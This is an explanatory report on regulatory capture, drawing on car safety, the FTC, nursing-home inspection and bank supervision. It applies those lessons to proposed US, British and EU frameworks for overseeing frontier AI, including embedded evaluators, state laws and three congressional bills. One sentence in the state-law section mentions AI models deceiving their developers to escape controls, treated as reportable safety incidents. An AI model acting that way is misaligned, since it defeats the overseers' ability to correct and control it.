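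The car-safety regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is a better example of entrepreneurial politics. Congress created it in 1966 to write rules forcing carmakers to build safer cars. By the mid-1980s it had largely given up writing rules and mostly ordered recalls of defective cars. Recalls look tough, but they can't make a poor design safe if no part is defective, and many owners ignore them. About 75 per cent of recalled cars came back for repair between 1966 and 1974 when the manufacturer paid, but the average rate had fallen to about 50 per cent by 1980.

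Mashaw and Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* that the legal environment caused this retreat, not industry pressure, though it looks like capture. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, they explain that courts repeatedly rejected the agency's rules before they took effect but readily supported recalls, and that Congress sent similar signals. In 1972, for example, a federal appeals court sent back a rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough.

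Carmakers brought that case, so industry pressure and the legal environment are hard to separate. But beating a regulator in open court is different from winning over its officials. The courts also didn't always side with the carmakers. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's cancellation of the restraint rule and remarked that carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

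### The Federal Trade Commission and the "national nanny"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows that an old agency can start a conflict with industry as readily as a new one. In 1969, when the FTC was 55 years old, Nader's team and an American Bar Association commission each published a report criticizing it. Congress then pressed it to do more for consumers, and at the end of 1974 passed a law confirming that it could write rules for whole industries. Michael Pertschuk became chairman in 1977 after 14 years on the staff of the Senate committee that oversaw the FTC, and he assumed that Congress was still on his side.

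In 1978 the FTC proposed banning all television advertising to children too young to understand that commercials are meant to sell them something. For children aged roughly 8 to 11, it would have banned advertisements for sugary products that damage teeth. Westen, who ran the proceeding, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that it was later called the most radical initiative any agency had conceived. The Washington Post, a liberal newspaper whose support the FTC might have expected, wrote that the plan would make the agency "a great national nanny".

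Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies reportedly raised $16 million to fight the proposal. Funeral directors, used-car dealers, insurers and doctors had their own complaints about the FTC and joined the attack. They concentrated on the bill that renewed the FTC's authority to receive funding, which *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) calls the agency's "Achilles' heel". In 1979 the House voted about two to one to stop a rule that would make funeral directors list their prices. One congressman who usually supported the FTC told Pertschuk he couldn't help this time because his campaign treasurer was a funeral director.

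Unions, consumer groups and organisations of older people defended the FTC. Nearly a hundred newspaper editorials criticised Congress, and the television programme *60 Minutes* covered the dispute. In February 1980 President Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the agency. In April he told the legislators negotiating the final version which provisions he would reject, and the senators among them backed down. The FTC still ran out of money and closed for a day on 1 May.

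Congress passed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 that month. The funeral rule survived, as did an antitrust case against Sunkist, a cooperative of citrus growers. But the FTC could now restrict children's advertising only for being deceptive, no longer for being unfair. It could study the insurance industry only if a congressional committee asked it to, and the two houses together could veto any new rule.

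The FTC then retreated further than the law required. It dropped the children's advertising rule in 1981, after staff found no workable remedy. It didn't ask permission to resume its insurance studies, and it hesitated to propose a rule requiring stronger cigarette warnings. GAO (1982) counted only two final rules that the FTC had submitted to Congress under the new procedure. Congress vetoed one of them, on used cars.

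Most of these details come from Pertschuk, who had a reputation to defend, though he admits that some of the FTC's proposals were too broad and that he neglected the legislators who controlled its budget. His account describes retaliation more than capture, because the industries went to Congress after failing to persuade the FTC. The CFPB's early conflicts with lenders brought a similar response. But retaliation can have much the same result as capture once officials start avoiding subjects that might provoke another attack. It is hard to say how much of the FTC's caution came from fear of retaliation, since voters and legislators were also turning against regulation in general.

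### Keeping supporters after the fight

The funeral rule finally took effect in 1984. Pertschuk, who had expected Congress to veto it, thought it had unusual advantages. Anyone could understand a price list, older people were organised and cared about the subject, and funeral directors had little support from other businesses, with even the Chamber of Commerce declining to back them.

Sabatier (1975), in *Social movements and regulatory agencies*, had already suggested that an agency might avoid the decline Bernstein described by helping to keep supporters like these together. He used case studies of air-pollution regulation to ask when an agency will try to do this, and when its supporters can monitor policy well enough to prevent backsliding after the public loses interest. In the late 1960s the federal air-pollution agency helped local citizens' groups take part in hearings on air-quality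 standards, which gave them experience of the technical arguments and a reason to stay involved.

Case studies like these can show how supporters protect an agency, but not how often they succeed. American agencies can also do only so much to organise their own defenders, because federal law bars them from spending public money on lobbying Congress. The FTC got round this by giving its allies background documents and letting them make the public case. Supporters can also be partisan, and an agency that depends on one group for its survival may find it hard to oppose that group.

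### Do officials' careers matter?

Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, looked for capture among individual officials, using data on Australian government inspectors of nursing homes. They found three separate attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture:

- identifying with the industry;
- sympathising with the particular problems that homes had in meeting the standards;
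- not believing in tough enforcement.

An inspector could have one of these attitudes without the others. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough in their views. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted the other two attitudes, but having worked there in the past did not.

Inspectors' attitudes and job histories explained little of how tough they were in practice. An inspector who sympathised with managers might still fail a bad home, perhaps because the rules or colleagues left little choice. Makkai and Braithwaite therefore treat capture as situational rather than as a lasting character trait, and they think bans on hiring from industry are a mistake. The finding comes from one service in one country, where inspectors had standards to apply. Past jobs might matter more for a commissioner who sets the standards.

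More recent research also suggests that an industry background matters less the longer a regulator serves. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a study in which regulators who came from the industry showed some bias even when they had nothing to gain, but the bias faded after several years in the job.

Tough nursing home inspectors in Australia were more likely than lenient ones to leave the agency. Homes may have wanted to hire them, but conflict can also wear people out. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes an American nursing home with rats, untrained staff and serious medication errors. The inspectors thought it should probably close, but they took only weak action. A lawyer for another home had recently questioned them so harshly that they felt "washed out", and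 they didn't want to go through that again.

Conflict also gives firms a reason to hire former regulators. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 1.9 million people in senior corporate jobs in the United States. Firms tended to hire former regulators when regulation was increasing or when they were being fined. Afterwards, the firms most prone to cheating were fined less often. The former regulators may have used their contacts or taught the firms to obey the rules. Cox and Thomas wrote in *Revolving Elites* (2019) that research had not settled whether the revolving door for enforcement staff weakened the Securities and Exchange Commission.

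### The cost of constant fighting

An agency that regularly punishes firms seems less likely to be captured, but it loses some of their cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate this with a model by the political scientist John Scholz. In the model, a factory can try to cut pollution or evade the rules, and an agency can be flexible about minor breaches or insist on every detail. The table gives the tons of pollution removed each year and the cost to the factory.

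| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory cooperates** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Factory evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the factory and the agency meet only once, each gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The factory saves $1 million by evading, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict. They therefore end up removing 75 tons for $3 million, when cooperation would have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

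Repeated meetings can solve this problem. The agency can start out flexible, punish the factory when it evades the rules, and forgive it once it complies again. With these figures, the strategy can sustain cooperation if each side values a benefit in the next round at more than half as much as the same benefit now. But the corrupt bargains Martimort describes also depend on repeated meetings, so the conditions that make honest cooperation possible also make capture easier.

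A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite fits this worry. Agencies were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw a single industry or a small number of firms, if the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, or if many inspectors came from the industry. Fewer prosecutions could be a sign of capture or of successful cooperation. Related research, using data that Ayres and Braithwaite call "highly speculative", found that corruption was more likely where agencies had close relations with an industry and also punished it regularly. An official who can credibly threaten a fine can take a bribe not to impose it, so regular enforcement alone may not keep an agency honest.

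Conflict with industry can also cut a regulator off from information. Rickwood and Braithwaite (1994), in *Why Openness with Health Inspectors Pays*, studied 410 Australian nursing homes and found that good homes tended to be open with inspectors while poor ones were not. Good homes have less to hide, which probably explains much of this, but managers who expect a prosecution also have reason to say as little as possible. For Reiss (2012), only evidence can settle when closeness to industry helps a regulator.

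Of the three kinds of conflict, a hostile founding has the clearest effect, but the effect is on how an agency begins. The evidence suggests that officials' careers predict their views better than their actions. Firm but forgiving enforcement is more promising, though the argument that it protects against capture still rests more on theory than on tests.

### A formal role for public-interest groups

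Agencies often try to prevent capture by moving inspectors around or limiting their discretion, but both methods make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which would bring a public-interest group into the relationship between the agency and the firm. The group would have three powers:

- to see all the information the regulator has;
- to take part when the regulator and the firm negotiate;
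- to sue or prosecute under the same law if the regulator fails to act.

Workplace safety is the simplest example. An elected union representative could accompany the inspector, question managers at the meeting afterwards, and take the company to court if the inspector ignored a serious danger. Most Australian states had recently introduced similar reforms. The inspector could still be flexible about minor breaches, but a deal with the company would be much harder to keep secret.

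The group can be a charity or a set of businesses. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies might be good at challenging weak rules on the quality of cars, and flour millers at exposing a cosy arrangement that kept wheat prices high. The group needs a reason to object and enough knowledge to do it well. Where no such group exists, or it can't afford experts, legal rights alone won't help much.

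Industry could also capture the public-interest group. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for its place and giving them the same information, so that a group that became lenient toward industry would risk losing its seat. Even the possibility of a challenge might help. In the early 1980s Australia's consumer federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes declined a seat on another committee but asked for its drafts, which let that committee know the federation might still step in.

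The critique *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that this underestimates how many subtle ways interest groups can influence policy. For example, a union might ignore a danger in order to protect jobs, or use the threat of prosecution to win a pay dispute. In their 1991 article *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked researchers to find out where it holds.

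## What forms of AI oversight exist or are proposed?

Tripartism would give an outside group the right to see how a regulator deals with a firm. Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, but only because the companies invited them. As of December 2026, the United States has no dedicated AI regulator. It relies on state laws, the powers of existing federal agencies and direct pressure from the White House.

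Members of Congress have proposed several new regulators, mostly for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. None of their bills is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Academics, former officials and AI companies have made other proposals. The proposals differ mainly over who would choose a regulator's leaders, pay for it and test the models, and who could overrule it.

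### What federal agencies do now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is the closest thing to a federal AI regulator. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It works with companies that agree to let the government evaluate their models. Its appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

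Other agencies apply older laws to AI in their own fields. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over deceptive claims about an AI product, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI that works as a medical device. Neither has a general duty to check whether a frontier model is dangerous. An executive order in June 2026 gave several agencies extra cybersecurity tasks. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the order also called for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity that companies could choose to join.

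The administration has sometimes acted more forcefully. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's approach in October as de facto licensing. The government had not published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Courts and legislators have little to check when the rules are secret and officials settle cases by negotiation.

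Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a White House task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two senators, one from each party, have urged him to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The developers would therefore choose their own auditors, and no federal statute yet sets the auditors' qualifications.

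### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers had little guaranteed access to AI models. In July 2026, policy researchers Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies granted access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

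OpenAI chose four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and agreed a separate scope of work with each. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but not similar authority, since METR can't order Anthropic to change anything. Each company also picked its own evaluators, and no law requires it to keep them. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies everywhere, calling them one of the most promising ideas he had heard.

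### State laws

California and New York require the largest frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to state officials. In California, the reports go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the elected attorney general enforces the law. New York gave the work to a small, specialist new office inside its Department of Financial Services, an older regulator that already supervises banks and insurers. The governor appoints the department's head.

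These laws depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. Illinois will soon go further by requiring frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. California will soon designate and oversee private organisations that verify AI risks.

State and federal lawmakers have borrowed from each other, but their definitions differ in important ways. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws treat some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls as critical safety incidents. A June 2026 federal draft left out such deception, but the bill that followed in July included it.

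### Britain and the European Union

The British government decided in 2023 not to create an AI regulator. Its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own sectors. The Information Commissioner's Office handles personal data, for instance, and the Financial Conduct Authority handles banks and investment firms. Both rely largely on fees, but the Financial Conduct Authority collects them from the firms it supervises, while the Information Commissioner's Office collects them from a very large number of organisations that use personal data.

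General-purpose AI models don't belong to any one sector. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests these models and employs its own technical staff. But ministers set it up as a research body, without the power to demand a model from a company or block its release.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines a central body with national ones. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that make general-purpose models. The EU budget funds the office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge these fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

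National authorities supervise most other uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and each country decides how to organise them. Spain created a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023. It isn't fully separate from the government, because the state secretary responsible for digital policy presides over it. Other Spanish bodies, such as the data protection authority, still handle some of the supervision.

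Ireland spread the job much more widely, naming 15 authorities in September 2025, among them the central bank, the medicines regulator and the Data Protection Commission. It also planned a central office to coordinate them. Each authority keeps its own leaders, budget and staff, so a hospital and a bank using similar software could answer to different regulators. Under either country's arrangement, the AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models.

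### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

The three main bills in Congress would all put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, but they would give it different powers. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
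| Who tests models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest public history. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version in July 2026. It would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint an under secretary for AI security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license private "independent verification organisations". Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have had to hire one of these organisations to assess whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected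 benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

A company that hires its own verifier can look for a lenient one. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), tried to prevent this. It required verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

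Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer was using it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew the final order after making a new finding. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

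The July bill provided much less for the regulator itself. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for creating the under secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorised no budget and no special pay for experts, and allowed very few fees, yet the office would have had to write its main rules within 180 days. The under secretary would not have needed Senate confirmation, unlike the Commerce Department's other under secretaries.

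An earlier, more generous draft from June would have given the work to CAISI, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). That was more than six times CAISI's budget, and the draft also allowed higher pay for technical experts. Separately, a House committee in June approved Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

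The July bill also defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so the office could not have responded if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

Trahan has since revised the bill's terms on leadership and state law, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations had asked the Senate to preserve such laws. They also wanted the government, not companies, to set binding safety standards, and independent audits to be compulsory.

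The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what they asked for. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

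Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package of AI bills, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues think its licensing system would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. That could make the practice more predictable, since a statute, unlike many informal deals, is public.

All three bills would leave important decisions to a department that answers to the president. The Commerce Department's main purpose is to help American business, so its AI regulator might face a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promotion and safety.

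### Other homes for a regulator

Some members of Congress want departments other than Commerce to oversee AI. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department run compulsory tests of the most powerful models before their release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress passed several of these bills, it would divide AI oversight among federal departments.

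Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If the department followed the usual pattern for Cabinet departments, the president would nominate its head, the Senate would confirm the choice, and Congress would set its budget each year.

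In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2026) prefers a commission of five members, including a chair, because a group would deliberate more and bring in more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules and impose fines. Courts could review its rules and fines, and it would generally have to weigh costs and benefits when making rules. Sunstein is unsure whether it should license models or whether AI companies should pay for it.

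Sunstein would prefer to make the commission independent of the president, but he thinks *Trump v. Slaughter* probably rules this out. Instead, a president could publicly promise to remove members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, and a later president would not have made it, so it would protect the commission much less than a statute once could have.

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue for an expert agency with a much broader job. AI companies train their models on personal data, run them on cloud computers owned by a few companies, and reach users through search engines and app stores. They argue that Congress never properly regulated those markets, so a law covering only a few frontier developers would miss many of the problems. The agency they propose would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection, and prepare for later technologies.

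### A standards body that AI companies pay for

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that the AI labs would fund (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would test models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. He based it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms.

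Companies would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and deception. Submission would be voluntary at first, then mandatory for models released in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

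In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think such a body could work, but they identify five problems its designers would have to solve. One is keeping it independent. Before 2008, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the financial crisis showed how much harm that arrangement could do. FINRA relies on its public board members to protect its independence, but they too can develop conflicts of interest over time.

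A body that tested every leading model before release would face harder national security problems than FINRA does, because it would learn military secrets and become an obvious target for spies. Close ties to the intelligence agencies might protect those secrets but make the body less accountable to the public. Foreign governments may not accept standards from an American body funded by American companies, and the public may not trust it if it ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

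The remaining problems are practical. The body would need guaranteed access to models and enough experts to test them, but most of those experts now work in the private sector. It would also need reliable tests, but existing ones quickly become too easy, and a model can change after it has passed.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would first separate the jobs of deciding what counts as safe, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. AI companies could pay for the tools, but none of their money should fund setting safety standards. This would address the most obvious conflict of interest, but the standards would need steady funding from someone else.

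Ramzanali and Lenhart make the more basic objection that FINRA enforces securities laws Congress passed, under the SEC's supervision, while an AI body would have no comparable federal law to enforce unless Congress wrote one.

### Which companies want what?

AI companies disagree about whether there should be a national regulator. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

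A company can support AI oversight in general without supporting a particular bill. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, which includes evaluations of severe risks, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on testing methods that don't exist yet. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry disliked the stricter parts of the June draft in Congress, such as its audits and data-sharing rules.

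Anthropic drafted a bill, which Politico published in October after it leaked. Like the July version of FRONTIER, it would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI. But evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

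The two bills also differ over who has to go to court. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could stop a dangerous model and the developer could then challenge the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a federal judge, who would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

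Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks Anthropic put its business interests first, and also suggests that it wanted protection from a government that had treated it capriciously. Worrying about such treatment is reasonable after the export controls in June, since a president could use emergency powers against a company for political reasons. But court review after an emergency order would also guard against abuse, without leaving a dangerous model in use while the judge decides.

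Hashim concedes that the draft improves on FRONTIER in some respects, including company security and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

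## Would a dedicated AI regulator be easier to capture than distributed oversight?

The bills before Congress would make one new office responsible for frontier AI, while the United States and Britain currently leave most AI oversight to agencies that also have other responsibilities. A single office would be an obvious target for AI companies seeking influence. But dividing oversight among agencies does little to prevent capture if they all get their information from the same few developers.

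No study has yet measured capture under different forms of AI oversight. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, but it assesses the written policies, not how well they are enforced. Most of the evidence therefore comes from economic theory and other industries.

### One regulator or several

The law professor Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that an agency that oversees one industry is easier to capture than an agency that oversees several. Its officials hear mostly from that industry, their knowledge is worth most to employers there, and the agency would have no purpose without it. An agency with several industries hears competing demands and can survive a quarrel with any one of them. The Australian agencies that oversaw a single industry also prosecuted less, which weakly supports Macey's argument.

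The argument has limits, because a broad agency can ignore one of its industries, as the TSA did with pipelines. AI is also not quite a single industry. Banks, hospitals and schools use it, and they would lobby a regulator that covered all its uses. Macey's warning applies best to an agency that oversees only the few companies building frontier models.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, give a different reason to prefer several regulators. They show mathematically that dividing tasks and information among officials can reduce the harm from capture, even if no official is especially honest, because each official knows only part of what a firm wants to hide and so can offer the firm less by keeping quiet.

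In an example with invented numbers, a firm has two secrets. It earns an extra 10 if the government learns neither, 3 if the government learns only one, and nothing extra if the government learns both.

| Who is selling silence | Most that silence is worth to the firm |
|---|---|
| One official who knows both secrets | 10 |
| An official who knows one secret, if the other secret stays hidden | 7 |
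| An official who knows one secret, if the other secret is already out | 3 |

If two officials know one secret each, and neither can tell what the other has done, each can ask for a bribe of 3 to stay silent and be sure the firm will accept. Together they get 6, whereas a single official who knew both secrets could have got 10. The government can then keep them honest with rewards worth slightly more than 6 in total. The advantage of dividing oversight disappears if the officials coordinate, because together they know both secrets. It can also disappear if each is confident that the other will stay silent, since each may then hold out for 7.

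The example works only because the officials know different things. Fifteen agencies that read the same safety report from an AI developer all get the same information. One agency that tests models and another that inspects the company's security would fit the theory better.

In a related model, Martimort (1999, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*) finds that replacing one regulator with two reduces what a firm gains from its private information but also makes regulation less efficient.

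### When two regulators share the same banks

American banking allows an unusually direct comparison of state and federal regulators. Since the mid-1990s, state examiners and federal examiners from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. Because the turns follow the calendar, federal examiners shouldn't systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape.

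*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these rotations to compare federal and state examiners' ratings of the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who were more likely to raise it again. The gap was widest in the score for management quality, which leaves the most room for judgment. It also grew when the local economy was weak, which is when strict supervision would have been most useful.

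States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and dealing with troubled banks there cost more. Other differences between states could explain part of this. But leniency towards a particular bank also predicted later trouble at that bank, which makes it harder to argue that state examiners were lenient merely because they were better informed.

Capture may not be the reason for the gap. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it mainly to state officials' concern for the local economy and their shortage of money and skilled staff. They found no support for the theory that officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) concluded that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states, so the data seem open to interpretation.

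The finding about concern for the local economy may be the most relevant to AI. California is home to several leading developers and would have reasons to go easy on them that Illinois would not. Ireland was in a similar position in European privacy enforcement.

It also matters whether regulators work at the same time or take turns. Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners could both inspect a bank in the same period. Taking turns saved banks paperwork, but Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient than when the stricter regulator was always present. A second regulator therefore adds protection if it can act alongside the first, but may reduce protection if the two take turns.

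### How AI companies influence policy

The most detailed research on capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. They asked which channels of industry influence mattered most in US policy.

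| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information the government sees | 9 |
| The social or technical status of company leaders | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
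| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

These figures count experts' opinions and don't measure influence. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three interviews covered the possibility that companies would use regulation to hold back competitors, and one expert dismissed it because a new company already needs billions of dollars to train a leading model. The danger the experts described is therefore closer to corrosive capture than to the kind that worried Stigler.

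None of the experts thought companies were then trying to capture regulators by influencing how regulatory institutions were structured. That finding is now out of date, because Anthropic has since drafted its own federal bill and several company leaders have praised the idea of a standards body that AI companies would fund. Companies now clearly have preferences about regulatory structure, though they may have legitimate reasons for them.

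Agenda-setting, the most common channel, mostly influences legislators and the public before any agency makes a decision, so dividing oversight among several agencies would do little about it. Wei and colleagues recommend remedies including more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, and disclosure of industry contacts. A government could adopt all of these with one regulator or with many.

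Distributed oversight faces a particular difficulty because it depends on older laws. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports researchers' findings that large AI companies have violated antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws or interpreted them in contentious ways. Existing agencies have to enforce those laws. An agency that loses its first case about AI, or never brings one, may leave companies free to continue these practices for years.

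### The case against a central regulator

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central government regulator would become a "legal chokepoint". AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and all of them could lobby the same office. For instance, lawyers might seek a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to check any legal advice from an AI system. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly rather than pass them to a supposedly technical agency.

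Macey would expect these rival lobbies to protect a regulator from capture by the AI industry, because it would hear from other interests too. Ball expects them to use the regulator to hold AI back. Both could be right, since a regulator can escape capture by AI companies and still make bad rules to please lawyers. A narrow mandate covering only catastrophic risks from frontier models would give the other professions less to lobby for, but the regulator would then hear mainly from developers.

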